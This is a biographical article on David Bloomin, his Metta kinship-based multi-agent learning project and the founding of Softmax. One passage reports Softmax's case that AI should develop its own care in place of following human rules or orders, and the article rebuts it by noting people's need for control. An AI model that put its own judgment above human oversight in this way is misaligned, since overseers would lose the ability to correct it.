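# David Bloomin: from software engineering to co-founding the AI alignment company Softmax

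## Software engineering, an early AGI startup and the Plurality Institute

David Bloomin is a software engineer and a co-founder of Softmax, a company that studies AI alignment through simulations of many learning agents. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with people's. Bloomin became publicly known through Softmax in 2025. Before that, he had built computer infrastructure at Google, at Facebook and at Asana, which makes work-management software, and had co-founded the Plurality Institute, which promotes research on how people cooperate.

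His work draws on ideas from machine learning, neuroscience and economics. In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a program that observes and acts) tries things out in an environment, receives a reward when the results are good, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment, so the problem each one faces keeps changing as the others improve. Programs that learned chess or Go by playing against themselves worked this way, because every gain in skill also produced a harder opponent.

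Active inference is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things perceive and act to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. An animal that expects to be warm but feels cold can revise its expectation or walk into the sunlight. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems that its members could not solve alone.

### From high school to Asana

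The fullest account of Bloomin's career is his own, a summary of just over two minutes near the start of Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Economics, deep learning, and basal cognition*. In that episode he talks with the biologist Michael Levin and with Benjamin Lyons, a former stockbroker who studies the economics of collective intelligence. Bloomin dates his interest in AI to high school, when he read Ray Kurzweil's 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. After that he kept "dipping in and out" of a field that did not seem ready. He mentions college without naming it, and two short biographies, Softmax's *Who we are* and Foresight Institute's *David Bloomin*, list no university or degree.

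After college, Bloomin co-founded what he describes as one of the first startups working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn more or less any task rather than just one, such as playing chess. He dates the startup to the 2000s but does not name it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took part, but his role is unclear. The automatic transcript, which also renders the economist Glen Weyl's name as "Glenn Weil", reads "with Shane Legg, one of my co-founders, was our first employee". Legg may have been a co-founder or an employee, or "co-founders" may be left over from a remark about DeepMind.

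Legg's career narrows the search a little. According to an Oxford Martin School seminar notice, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, he worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, until he began a PhD in 2003. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, a third-party copy of his CV and a weak source, lists two such employers. One is Webmind, a project of AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which fits badly because Legg joined it in 1999. The other is Adaptive Intelligence Inc., where he was a senior software engineer from January to October 2002.

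That company's beginnings fit Bloomin's story better. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, the entrepreneur Peter Voss (2001) announced on 10 December that he had started a firm to develop and sell a general intelligence engine. He was looking for programmers, partners and investors, and offered equity and remote work. Legg started the next month, from Wellington in New Zealand, which is about what one would expect of a first employee. But Voss wrote as the sole founder and did not mention Bloomin, and Bloomin does not mention Voss. The match is based on the dates and on Legg's involvement, and it would be wrong if Legg had also worked for a startup that his CV omits. The name of the startup in Bloomin's story, and Legg's part in it, therefore remain uncertain.

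Few people were trying to build AGI at the time, and the term itself was new. In an interview for Intel, Voss recalled choosing "artificial general intelligence" with Goertzel and Legg as the title of a book they wrote in 2002. His chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), gives some idea of what an AGI startup then worked on. It described a prototype that was to learn by interacting with its surroundings, without being programmed for any particular task. The prototype was to reach roughly the level of an animal before anyone tried language or logic. In one test, the program steered an object around a virtual world, past obstacles and towards hidden rewards. Voss believed that the hardware and software of 2002 were adequate for building AGI.

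Bloomin went to work at Google, Facebook and Asana instead. He told the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that he did some machine learning there but spent most of his time on large distributed systems, in which many computers share one job. Softmax's biography of him says he did infrastructure work at the three companies for two decades. The biography from Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, says he worked at "early-stage" Google, Facebook and Asana, which suggests that he joined each fairly soon after its founding. Neither biography gives dates, job titles or the names of any systems he built, so they don't show how senior he was or which products he contributed to.

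### Friston, GPUs and a game engine

About three years before the conversation with Levin, Bloomin left his job and returned to AI. The podcast is undated, but Bloomin mentions that Weyl has a book "out now", *Plurality*, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The book appeared in 2024, so the recording probably dates from that year, which would put Bloomin's departure at about 2021.

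Friston's work was decisive for Bloomin, who thought it offered a theory of intelligence that "basically covers it", with nothing essential left to discover. He thought the hardware now existed too: GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks. He also noticed that the formulas of active inference look much like those of reinforcement learning.

A reinforcement learner picks the actions that maximise its expected total reward. An agent in active inference assigns a probability p(o) to each observation o it might make, with high probabilities for the observations it "prefers", and acts to bring those about, so in effect it seeks observations with high ln p(o). If the reward for an observation is set equal to ln p(o), both agents favour the same observations. The match is incomplete because active inference also gives the agent a reason to seek information for its own sake, and basic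 reinforcement learning does not.

"Basically covers it" is a strong claim, and Bloomin himself weakens it later in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He explains that active inference requires perfect Bayesian inference, in which the agent updates all its beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants. Real systems only approximate this, and the question is how to build or learn a good approximation. He adds that the networks in reinforcement learning were much smaller than language models, which had around 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), "because we just haven't figured out how to do it yet". So he thought he had a specification, but the method for training an agent to meet it was still missing, which is closer to an engineer's problem than to a neuroscientist's.

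By November 2023 Bloomin had published work in the field. *Neural MMO 2.0* (Suárez, Isola and colleagues, 2023) presents a platform for multi-agent reinforcement learning modelled on massively multiplayer online games. In the standard setting, 128 agents share a randomly generated map, where they forage for food and water, gather materials, fight, and trade on a common market. Bloomin is one of the paper's 18 authors, and the acknowledgements credit him alone with the "engine work for 2.0".

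The engine mattered because a reinforcement learner needs enormous amounts of experience, and the simulator that supplies it is often the bottleneck. Version 2.0 was a complete rewrite that kept the whole state of the game in flat arrays of numbers instead of the conventional hierarchy of separate objects. It ran at about 3,000 agent steps per second on one processor core, compared with 800 to 1,000 before. Bloomin had done this sort of infrastructure work for years and was now doing it for learning agents.

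A faster engine did not make the agents more interesting. Suárez and colleagues reported that even the best entries in the latest competition had failed to use all of the game's systems, and that agents on a team specialised only a little. They suspected that survival was so broad a goal that it always favoured some dominant strategy, so they introduced a system that lets researchers set agents many different tasks. Bloomin raises a similar worry about purely adversarial training in the talk with Levin, arguing that an agent that departs from the dominant strategy gets exploited before it can discover anything better.

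### The Plurality Institute

Bloomin's other project, the Plurality Institute, concerned cooperation among people. He says he co-founded it with Weyl, and both Softmax and Foresight Institute repeat this. Weyl is the more visible founder. The Santa Fe Institute podcast episode *Glen Weyl & Cris Moore on Plurality, Governance, and Decentralized Society* introduces him as the Plurality Institute's "founder-chair", and he uses it to invite academics to join a Plurality Research Network he had just set up. The Plurality Institute's team list includes Weyl, Tang, the political philosopher Danielle Allen and the computer scientist Michael Jordan, but not Bloomin. Softmax's biography of Bloomin says he "led research on multi-agent AI frameworks and governance methods" but doesn't make clear whether he did so at the Plurality Institute.

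Bloomin says the aim is to create an academic field of "plurality studies" to research how to scale up human cooperation. It would bring together political scientists, computer scientists, economists and people who work on peace building. The Plurality Institute describes itself as a hub for researchers on "plural technologies", online or offline systems that help diverse groups thrive and cooperate. Its examples include Pol.is, a platform for public deliberation, and Gitcoin, which communities use to fund shared projects. The institute runs an annual conference, symposia and workshops, and gives grants.

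Cris Moore, the physicist who appeared with Weyl on the Santa Fe Institute podcast, used information theory to argue for the value of difference. If ten very similar people tell you the same thing, you get somewhere between one and ten bits of information, because their opinions are correlated. Agreement among ten people from different backgrounds is better evidence. A group that wants to be well informed therefore has a practical reason to keep its members different from one another and to find ways for them to talk despite their differences.

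When Lyons asked what the institute had to do with AI, Bloomin answered that AI is one of several tools for collective intelligence, just as markets are one of several mechanisms for it. Comment sections are another mechanism, he said, because people go there to work out what they believe. Language models could calm the arguments there and steer people towards consensus.

He also named quadratic funding, a way of paying for public goods that Weyl has written about. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, or (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)², where each c is one person's gift. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, and a matching fund supplies $9,900 of it. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and no match. The formula rewards broad support, but a donor who splits $100 among a hundred fake accounts can also get the project $10,000.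 This is one reason to want another item on Bloomin's list, networks of trust that establish who people are and support the other mechanisms.

The most speculative of his examples is "vector prices", which he attributes to an unnamed researcher. Everyone would hold a basket of currencies and decide how much each is worth to them. Two people with similar values would prize each other's currencies, so each would automatically get a discount when they trade. Unlike an ordinary price, the price would then depend on how much the buyer and seller care about the same things. Bloomin presents all his examples as other people's ideas and cites no trial of any of them.

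### Action, beliefs and values

Bloomin made his most general statement about alignment in reply to Lyons's account of how groups coordinate. Lyons used the price system as his model. When someone needs more food, the price rises, so everyone else feels a little of that need and buys less, and whoever supplies the food shares in the benefit through revenue. In this way, Lyons said, people who look after themselves end up looking after each other. He compared an economy to traffic, in which drivers avoid crashes by signalling clearly where they mean to go.

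Bloomin thought that Lyons's traffic example was missing something. On a very narrow freeway, some cars will get through and others will have to wait, and there is no easy way to settle which. Every driver may signal perfectly and still want to go first. He therefore divides alignment into agreement on action, beliefs and values. Lyons's traffic achieves agreement on action, in which people who have common beliefs choose routes that do not collide. Agreement on beliefs means coming to share a picture of the world. Agreement on values has to deal with people who want different, perhaps opposite, things.

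On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast he argues that none of these three problems can be solved alone. People learn about what they care about, so those with different values ask different questions and learn different things. People with different beliefs will not agree on what to do. What people know also affects what they want. To extend his example, a driver who learns that the car behind is rushing someone to hospital may stop wanting to go first. A group therefore has to work on all three together, returning to each repeatedly. Bloomin grants that prices help with each of them, since they show how scarce a good is and let people give up what they value less for what they value more.

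Lyons objected that active inference eliminates the division. He cited the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that action drives perception and that goals underlie both. On this view, a goal is a kind of belief, a prior expectation about the world that the organism acts to fulfil, so knowing, acting and valuing are fundamentally one process. Lyons conceded that separating them can be useful in practice. He also doubted that people always need to agree on values, because a shoe buyer may have reasons that would baffle the seller, yet the sale goes through as long as both accept the price. He said he was unsure when such differences need attention and when a well-designed system takes care of them.

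Bloomin did not answer the objection and turned to his slides. It is awkward for him because it comes from the theory that he thinks covers intelligence. The objection works best for a single mind. Two drivers who each "expect" to go first cannot both be right, and calling their wishes predictions does not clear the bottleneck. A toll would get them through, as Lyons's shoe sale suggests, but it would favour the driver who started with more money. Bloomin's own research addresses conflicting goals more directly. His project Metta trains agents that share rewards, so that one agent gains when another does. In *Metta Learning*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, he presents the cooperation he hopes for as a vital step towards AI alignment.

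## Metta: training agents that share rewards

Metta, named after the Pali word for loving-kindness, is Bloomin's attempt to grow general intelligence and cooperation in the same simulated world. Many agents learn together in this world, and each receives part of the rewards that some of the others earn. In the abstract of his first Foresight Institute talk, Bloomin writes that this may produce agents that are both intelligent and cooperative. He was inspired by kin selection, the biological theory of why animals help their relatives.

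### Why an agent needs relatives

Bloomin explained his reasoning on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast. He defines an agent as any function that turns past observations into a next action. He describes general intelligence as a collection of methods for navigating unfamiliar situations, especially for balancing exploration (trying something new) against exploitation (using what already works). He argues that a neural network could learn these methods if it trained in an environment that rewarded them.

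Most of the argument is about the environment. An agent that trains in a single maze learns that maze and then has no reason to learn anything else. If the maze kept changing, memorising it would be useless, and the agent would do better to learn how to explore mazes and what to remember about them. Bloomin wants a world where there is always something new and useful to learn that the agent is ready to learn next. Agents there would get better at learning, which researchers call meta-learning.

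Other learners can supply the novelty, because they keep changing while the physics of a simulated world stays the same. Bloomin thinks that evolution worked this way and that most of the complexity an animal faces is in the minds of other animals. He compares this to a market, where a trick that makes money stops working once everyone copies it.

Bloomin thinks purely adversarial games leave agents too little room to experiment, because opponents punish an unusual strategy before the agent can improve it. Relatives, which share some of the agent's reward, would have less reason to exploit the strategy because they would lose reward too. In a world with every degree of kinship, from strangers to copies, agents could also form coalitions, break them and learn whom to trust. Bloomin hopes to train networks with billions of parameters in such a world to predict an agent's next action, much as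 a language model predicts the next piece of text.

His complaint about adversarial games is only partly right. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) point out in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* that self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and chess. They also cite a team game of hide-and-seek in which agents went through several distinct phases of strategy and learned to use tools. So competition can produce plenty of novelty, and ordinary teams already give an agent allies. Graded kinship adds relationships that don't fit into teams, because an agent can be close kin to two others that are unrelated to each other, and cooperate with both while they fight each other.

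A bigger gap in the argument is that agents could learn forever without becoming generally intelligent. They might keep finding new ways to outwit each other in one game without learning anything useful outside it. They might not even learn the whole game, as Suárez and colleagues had found with Neural MMO. In his abstract, Bloomin calls designing suitable environments a crucial challenge for the field.

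### The grid world

The introductory page (README) of Metta AI, the project's open-source code, describes a game played on a grid. Each agent sees only nearby squares. It collects diamonds, turns them into energy at charging stations, and uses the energy at a "heart altar" to earn reward. Actions also use energy, so agents have to learn to ration it.

Agents can also attack each other, which freezes the target for a while and lets the attacker steal its resources. A shield absorbs attacks but drains energy. Agents can give away energy or resources, and they can communicate with markers. Giving energy away makes sense only if the giver expects something in return or, through kinship, shares in the receiver's rewards.

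The README lists several kinship schemes. Each pair of agents can have a kinship score drawn at random from a distribution, or agents can belong to teams whose members are all related to one another. Larger groups can form hives, clans or families. Under a planned mate selection feature, agents would give something up to share future rewards with a partner. Each agent would then have an incentive to pick a capable partner and to look capable itself, and the README suggests that the resulting arms race of signals could make agents more intelligent.

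The README's installation options include one for Softmax employees, so this version dates from the company's time and may differ from Bloomin's original design. An earlier version of the game survives in a trained model that the user daveey uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face lists the account under Bloomin's name. The training run's identifier contains the date 20 March 2024, and its last log file dates from 21 March, so the model was uploaded that day or later. The run continued from an earlier one, so the project is somewhat older.

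In this run, 100 agents shared a 100-by-100 grid with 20 altars, 30 chargers and 200 generators. Each use of an altar took 100 energy and a charger supplied 50, so an agent typically needed two charges per use. Walking used no energy, unlike in the later README. An attack could freeze its victim for 5 to 100 steps, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps.

Kinship was probably switched off in this run, because the settings "rsm_num_families" and "rsm_family_reward" were both zero. The upload doesn't define "rsm", but the names suggest that the code could share rewards within families. The best saved model had a reward of 1.939 after about 1.43 billion steps. There is no matching run in which agents shared rewards, so this result can't show whether kinship helps.

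Bloomin presented Metta to the Foresight Institute at least twice. The recording of the first talk, *Metta Learning – Love Is All You Need*, is undated. The institute lists it just above the entries for its 2024 fellows, which weakly suggests that it dates from around then. Lyons mentioned seeing a YouTube talk by Bloomin that ended with remarks about love. If he meant this one, it came before the conversation with Levin, which probably took place in 2024. The other talk is *Metta Learning @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (Bloomin, 2025). The recording's page is dated 3 March 2025, presumably when the video went online, since the event's name puts the talk in 2024.

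### What a share of the reward changes

Kinship can change an agent's choices by giving it a reason to help others. Suppose an agent loses 3 units of reward by helping another agent gain 10 (these numbers are illustrative and do not come from Metta's code). If the helper receives a share k of the other's reward, its net gain is 10k − 3, so helping increases its reward only when k is greater than 0.3.

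The table compares three degrees of kinship. It also includes a larger sacrifice, in which the helper loses 8 units and the other agent gains 10, and a theft, which moves 10 units from the other agent to the thief with no further loss.

| Kinship | Help that costs 3 and gives 10 | Help that costs 8 and gives 10 | Theft of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −6 | +8 |
| 0.7 | +4 | −1 | +3 |
| 1 | +7 | +2 | 0 |

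At 0.2, an agent refuses to give even the help that takes less of its own reward, although the two agents together would be 7 units better off. At 0.7, it gives that help but not the kind that takes more. Only an agent at 1 helps whenever the total gain is positive.

The threshold of 0.3 is an instance of Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that a tendency to help relatives can spread through a population if rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Bloomin uses the example of brothers, who share half their genes on average, so your brother having two children spreads a gene as much as you having one.

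Rosseau and colleagues derive the same rule for reinforcement learning. They give each agent a string of "genes" and define the similarity h of two agents as the fraction of positions at which their strings match. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other's. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Under the shared reward, switching to cooperation changes an agent's reward by hb − c, whatever the other agent does, so an agent does better by cooperating exactly when hb > c. In biology, ancestry determines how related two animals are, but the designer of a simulation can choose any value for h.

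Bloomin says that two agents that fully share their goals are really one agent with a bad cognitive architecture, because it has to learn to pass messages to itself. At 70%, he calls them a "blended super agent". The table supports him at 100%, where moving reward from one copy to the other changes nothing. But the copies still see different parts of the grid, and both may run to the same charger. In Bloomin's division of alignment, sharing all rewards gets the agents to agree on values, but they still have to work out beliefs and action.

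Even in the "super agent" at 70% kinship, members can gain by stealing from each other, because theft benefits the thief at any kinship below 1 if the thief gains as much as the victim loses. In Metta, an attack also freezes the victim, which can make theft a net loss for the thief. For example, if a thief with kinship of 0.7 took 10 units and freezing cost the victim another 5, the thief would end up with 10 − 0.7 × 15 = −0.5. Whether close kin attack each other therefore depends on how the designer sets the costs of fighting as well as on kinship.

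### Families of strangers

Lyons asked Bloomin whether the system would still work if someone had secretly rearranged all the world's families so that nobody lived with genetic relatives.

Bloomin thought it would. Genes that lead animals to help their kin tend to spread, but animals cannot see genes, so they rely on rough signs of who their relatives are, and these signs determine whom they help. Artificial agents would learn in the same way. During training, a reliable marker would show each agent who its kin are, and the agent would get reward when good things happened to them, so it would learn to help agents with the marker. After training, when there are no more rewards, an experimenter could put the marker on anyone and the agent would treat them as kin.

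That answers Lyons's question, but it also means an agent can help the wrong party. In the example above, a stranger with a false marker gains 10 units each time and the helper loses 3. After training, the agent no longer receives rewards that could correct the mistake. An agent that had learned how to learn might notice that a supposed relative never helps back, especially if it had met impostors during training.

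If false markers appear during training, agents can adapt to them. If a fraction q of marked agents are genuine kin, with kinship of 0.7, an agent gains 7q − 3 on average by helping a marked agent, so helping is worthwhile when more than about 43% of the markers are genuine. Below that, agents should learn to ignore the marker, and real kin lose their help too. Forgers have a good reason to copy the marker until that happens. Bloomin might welcome this contest, since it would give the agents something new to learn.

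It is less desirable as a model of alignment. An AI system that had learned to help whoever carries a marker would help anyone who could copy the marker, and might treat a person without it as a stranger. Sharing rewards during training can make an agent act as though it cares about others, but whom it helps depends on the signs it has learned to use.

Lyons proposed a different explanation, drawn from the paper "The Sense of Should". On this view, people behave morally because their brains try to keep their social surroundings predictable, so the explanation doesn't require an evolved urge to help. Rearranged families would work because people could still learn what to expect from one another. Levin saw a parallel in a model he had published with Chris Fields, in which a cell stays close to its copies because they are the least surprising neighbours it could have.

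One of the guests, probably Lyons, objected that copies of a randomly behaving cell would be unpredictable, and that a cell needs neighbours that want to make its surroundings more predictable. (The transcript attributes the objection to Bloomin, but the line begins "Go ahead, David".) Levin agreed about random cells but doubted that real cells behave that way. Predictability still doesn't explain everything that Metta needs, because a neighbour can be predictable and harmful, like a thief who comes every night. The thief's victims would prefer a neighbour who shares their losses.

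### Measured results

Neither Metta AI's README nor Bloomin's talk abstract reports a measured effect of kinship, and the early upload did not test it. Other researchers have measured the effects of sharing rewards in simpler settings.

Metta's reward sharing, which its README calls "novel", uses an older basic mechanism. In *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022) linked agents in a network whose weights set how much each agent cares about another's success. Any novelty in Metta more likely lies in combining many degrees of kinship with a large competitive world.

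Rosseau and colleagues come closest to testing the part about kinship. They created 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each, and had them play prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Each agent could recognise its opponents but could not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above the threshold in Hamilton's rule, but they all defected when they did not share rewards.

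The reward formula makes cooperation the better choice above that threshold, so the result mostly confirms that simple learners can find it. It still supports Bloomin's reply to Lyons, because the agents learned whom to help just by recognising individuals. But no agent could pretend to be another, so the experiment did not test false markers.

In another experiment, Rosseau and colleagues removed even this ability, so each agent had to treat everyone it met the same way. They placed 64 agents in eight groups of identical members. Shared rewards still increased cooperation, especially when agents mostly met members of their own group. So a marker is unnecessary where relatives live close together. Like Bloomin, the researchers expect an arms race of ever better strategies, but they offer this as a hypothesis for richer environments.

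Sharing all rewards is not always best. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) let agents learn how much reward to keep, how much to share with their team and how much to share with everyone. Six agents in three teams of two played Cleanup, a grid game in which agents gain in the short term by acting selfishly but everyone earns more by cooperating. Each agent had one policy for playing and another that adjusted its sharing every 96 episodes. The agents began by sharing everything with everyone and ended up earning 34.2% more than a population that kept doing so.

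A likely reason is that an agent whose reward depends equally on six agents' actions can hardly tell what its own actions contributed. This is a problem for any "one agent" made of several learners, even when their goals are identical. Agents that shared rewards only within teams did slightly better than agents that learned how to share, but their rewards were distributed less equally. When Tilbury and Radke gave new agents the learned rules and kept those rules fixed, the new agents earned slightly more than the teams did, and their rewards were distributed much more equally.

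This gives some support to Bloomin's interest in the middle of the scale. But Metta's kinship schemes fix how agents are related, while Tilbury and Radke's agents choose how much to share. Metta's planned mate selection would have been closer to their approach. Neither study tested whether sharing rewards makes agents more generally intelligent, which is the more ambitious half of Bloomin's hypothesis.

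### Cells that bet

Bloomin also proposed to Levin and Lyons that an agent be built from many copies of a small network, which he calls a "neural cell". In ordinary reinforcement learning, one large network receives all the observations, reads and writes the memory, and chooses the actions. In Bloomin's design, each copy would be connected to only some of the observations, memory and actions, and the copies would have to organise themselves to solve the whole problem.

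This design is attractive because the cells could reuse what they learn. A large network may need the same method, such as fitting a trend to data, in many places, and has to learn it separately in each. If all the cells are copies of one network, training has to find the method only once. Bloomin imagined training a network of a million parameters and copying it as often as needed, instead of training one with 100 billion.

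The cells need some way to coordinate, which Bloomin calls "cognitive glue". He first thought of an economy in which cells buy and sell observations and memories. He then considered auctions and prediction markets before settling on simple bets. At each step a cell does the following:

1. It predicts what its inputs will be at the next step and bets some of its limited energy on the prediction.
2. It spends energy on votes for what its outputs should be. An output may move the agent or go to another cell.
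3. It sees the actual inputs and receives energy for the bets it won.

Bloomin did not specify how bets would pay out, but suppose two cells watch the same sensor and bet 5 units each on different readings. If the winner takes all 10, it can spend them on votes about where the agent should go next. Several cells watch each input, so a cell does best to bet where it predicts better than the others. Cells that predict their part of the world well gain more influence over what the agent does there.

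But a cell that predicts well does not necessarily vote well. The easiest input to predict is one that never changes, so a cell could build up energy by voting to keep the agent in front of a blank wall. Bloomin wants to train the cells on the agent's overall objective, which should discourage this, but he did not explain how that reward would combine with the energy from bets. Votes can also make bets come true, which is how action is supposed to work in active inference but resembles match-fixing in a betting market.

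Bloomin called the scheme "hand-wavy" and said he needed help from economics. Lyons agreed that the scheme was an economy but had no practical advice that day. He suggested that Bloomin talk to specialists in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to produce a good result for the group, and named the Nobel laureate Eric Maskin.

The agents in the March 2024 model ran on a conventional recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, instead of betting cells. The model was also far smaller than the networks Bloomin hoped to train. Its saved file is about 80 megabytes, enough for at most 20 million parameters at the usual four bytes each.

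## Founding Softmax with Emmett Shear and Adam Goldstein

In March 2025, a year after the early Metta upload, Bloomin, Emmett Shear and Adam Goldstein publicly launched Softmax in San Francisco with about ten people. Shear gave his first interview about it to the journalist Ashlee Vance, who described Softmax in Core Memory as part research lab and part aspiring business. Shear told Vance that the same general principles should govern alignment in an ant colony, a human team and the cells of a body. Softmax aimed to find those principles and use them to align the goals of people and AI systems.

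### From Stem AI to Softmax

Before its launch as Softmax, the company was almost certainly called Stem AI. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Shear was chief executive of Stem AI, a startup incorporated in June 2023, and that Goldstein was a co-founder (the article is copied in steamdeveloper.pages.dev's *Emmett Shear*). According to trademarkregistration.app's *SOFTMAX*, Stem AI applied to register "Softmax" as a trademark on 6 March 2025. The application describes AI that "understands, cooperates with, and aligns with" human behaviour, preferences and ethics, the same words TechCrunch had quoted from an earlier Stem AI application.

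Bloomin's joining date is less clear. Tubefilter's *Former Twitch CEO Emmett Shear has a new AI startup* (2024), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting, names only Shear and Goldstein as founders. Bloomin may have joined between then and the launch, or he may have been involved from the start without reporters noticing, since Stem AI was keeping quiet about its work.

Tubefilter, citing the data firm PitchBook, reported that Softmax raised a $41 million seed round in 2024 from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Deep Tech Week's *Softmax* dates the funding to 2025, gives no amount, and adds Lionheart Ventures and Plural as investors. These could be two rounds or one round with a wrong date.

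Softmax had not yet settled what it would sell. Its trademark application covers software and consultancy. But *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of a June 2025 interview, reports that Shear compared the company to pharmaceutical research, where there is no business model until someone discovers something worth commercialising. He wanted to discover the principles of alignment first and then scale them up.

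### What each founder brought

Shear was the best known of the three. He co-founded the video site Justin.tv and ran its offshoot Twitch until March 2023. That November, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and made Shear interim chief. Two days later OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, which is why Softmax calls Shear OpenAI's "extremely interim CEO". Softmax also says he researched alignment and agency independently before co-founding the company. If Stem AI incorporated in June 2023, he had about three months between leaving Twitch and starting it, so some of that research probably overlapped with the new company. He had publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction, at between 5 and 50 percent.

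Goldstein co-founded the travel booking site Hipmunk, which Concur bought in 2016, and later started an incubator for biological research. He spent a year as a visiting scientist in Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, where, according to the TechCrunch article, he developed models of biological systems with a focus on cancer. Softmax says he also studied cell signalling, bioelectricity and basal cognition (simple forms of sensing and deciding, found even in single cells) there. The company credits him with bringing the organic alignment thesis into its multi-agent research.

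Bloomin brought two decades of infrastructure work and his research on multi-agent learning to Softmax. The company's team page gives his title as "Founder". His colleagues Malcolm Handley, Asana's first employee, and S. Alex Smith, who led Asana's infrastructure organisation, also come from Asana. Softmax doesn't say whether Bloomin recruited them.

It is unclear from the founders' biographies how the three met. Shear and Goldstein may have met through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, where both had been partners. Levin is another possible connection, since Goldstein worked in his laboratory, Bloomin presented his own ideas to him, and Softmax has named him as a collaborator, but there is no evidence that he introduced any of the founders.

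Goldstein has since stepped back. An undated festival biography, HowTheLightGetsIn's *Adam Goldstein*, describes him as Softmax's co-founder, chairman and head of research, but Softmax now lists him as "Board Member and Founder Emeritus". He most likely changed roles between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The biography probably dates from after the launch, because it opens with a version of what Shear told Vance about ants and humans. Softmax's team page mentions a paper at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference held in October, so the page can hardly be older than mid-2025. Deep Tech Week's profile, which has an indexing date of 11 May 2026, names only Shear and Bloomin as co-founders. This is weak evidence for the later limit, because the profile could have left Goldstein out for some other reason.

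Softmax's team page lists 21 people besides Shear and Bloomin, so the company has roughly doubled in size since its launch.

### Organic and hierarchical alignment

Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. Organic alignment happens when individuals who depend on one another take on a common goal, the healthy development and flourishing of their group. They keep their own identities and find different roles in the group.

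The company's main example is a multicellular body. Liver cells and muscle cells do very different things, but both help the organism flourish. Together, the cells form a new individual with goals that are more than the sum of theirs. A dog, for example, can want to go for a walk even though none of its cells has any notion of one.

People form families, teams and nations in much the same way, with help from rituals, flags and stories. They do it by intuition, which Softmax compares to building without understanding structural physics. That can produce impressive buildings, but a skyscraper takes theory and calculation. The company therefore wants a mathematical theory of organic alignment, and it tests its ideas in simulations.

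Softmax plans to begin with agents that learn to align with each other in small groups. If this works, each group should behave like a larger, more capable agent. Those larger agents would then learn to align with one another, and their collective behaviour would become the training environment for the next level. Softmax hopes to repeat the cycle until the agents can enter into organic alignment with people. Each round is meant to make the agents both more capable and better aligned, so a mistake about alignment at one level would carry over into a stronger agent at the next.

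Softmax contrasts this with what it calls hierarchical alignment, in which someone writes rules or gives orders and the AI system follows them. It believes most AI labs rely on this approach. The approach works until the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI system gets smarter. Softmax calls it a "deceptive trap" because it works best on weak systems, where it matters least. In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, Shear argued that AI systems should develop genuine care for their local communities instead of following rigid rules.

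The argument is right about a weakness of obedience but leaves out one of its uses. People also want control over an AI system in case its goals turn out to be bad, and they need that control more as the system becomes more capable. The people in charge can improve too. For example, researchers on scalable oversight try to use AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones.

The body is also an unusually favourable example. In Bloomin's terms, its cells have a kinship close to 1. Nearly all of them carry the same genes, and a liver cell can pass those genes on only if the body reproduces. An AI system has no such tie to people. Softmax would have to get the same result from mutual dependence, which can end if one side stops needing the other. Evolution's frequent use of organic alignment also does not show that organic alignment works better than control, because evolution cannot design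 from the top down.

### How Metta fits in

Metta became part of Softmax's code. Metta AI's README has one installation option for Softmax employees and another for external collaborators. Public descriptions of the company's work also fit the project. Softmax says it runs multi-agent reinforcement learning in "simple game-like worlds", and TBPN Digest reports that the agents are small, conventional reinforcement learners, not language models. These sources don't establish when the code moved into the company or on what terms.

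By the time of this README, Metta had become a platform for other researchers. They can plug in their own agents, train them in an arena or on navigation tasks, and watch the results in a browser viewer called Mettascope, where a person can also take control of an agent and play. The research agenda includes tests of maze solving, cooperation and learning within a single episode. It also includes "surprise minimization", an idea central to active inference, which had drawn Bloomin back to AI. The copy of the code with this README has 3,091 commits, or saved sets of changes, but that total doesn't show how many Bloomin made.

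The README still presents kinship as central, whereas *Align to flourish* mentions neither kinship nor reward sharing. In Metta the designer sets the kinship, so agents start with a common interest and only have to learn how to act on it. In organic alignment the agents have to learn which group they belong to, what role to play in it and when to adopt its goals as their own, while the other agents are learning too.

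This is harder, but closer to the problem of aligning AI with people. A designer can give one simulated agent 70% of another's reward because the program calculates both rewards, but there is no such number for a person's flourishing.

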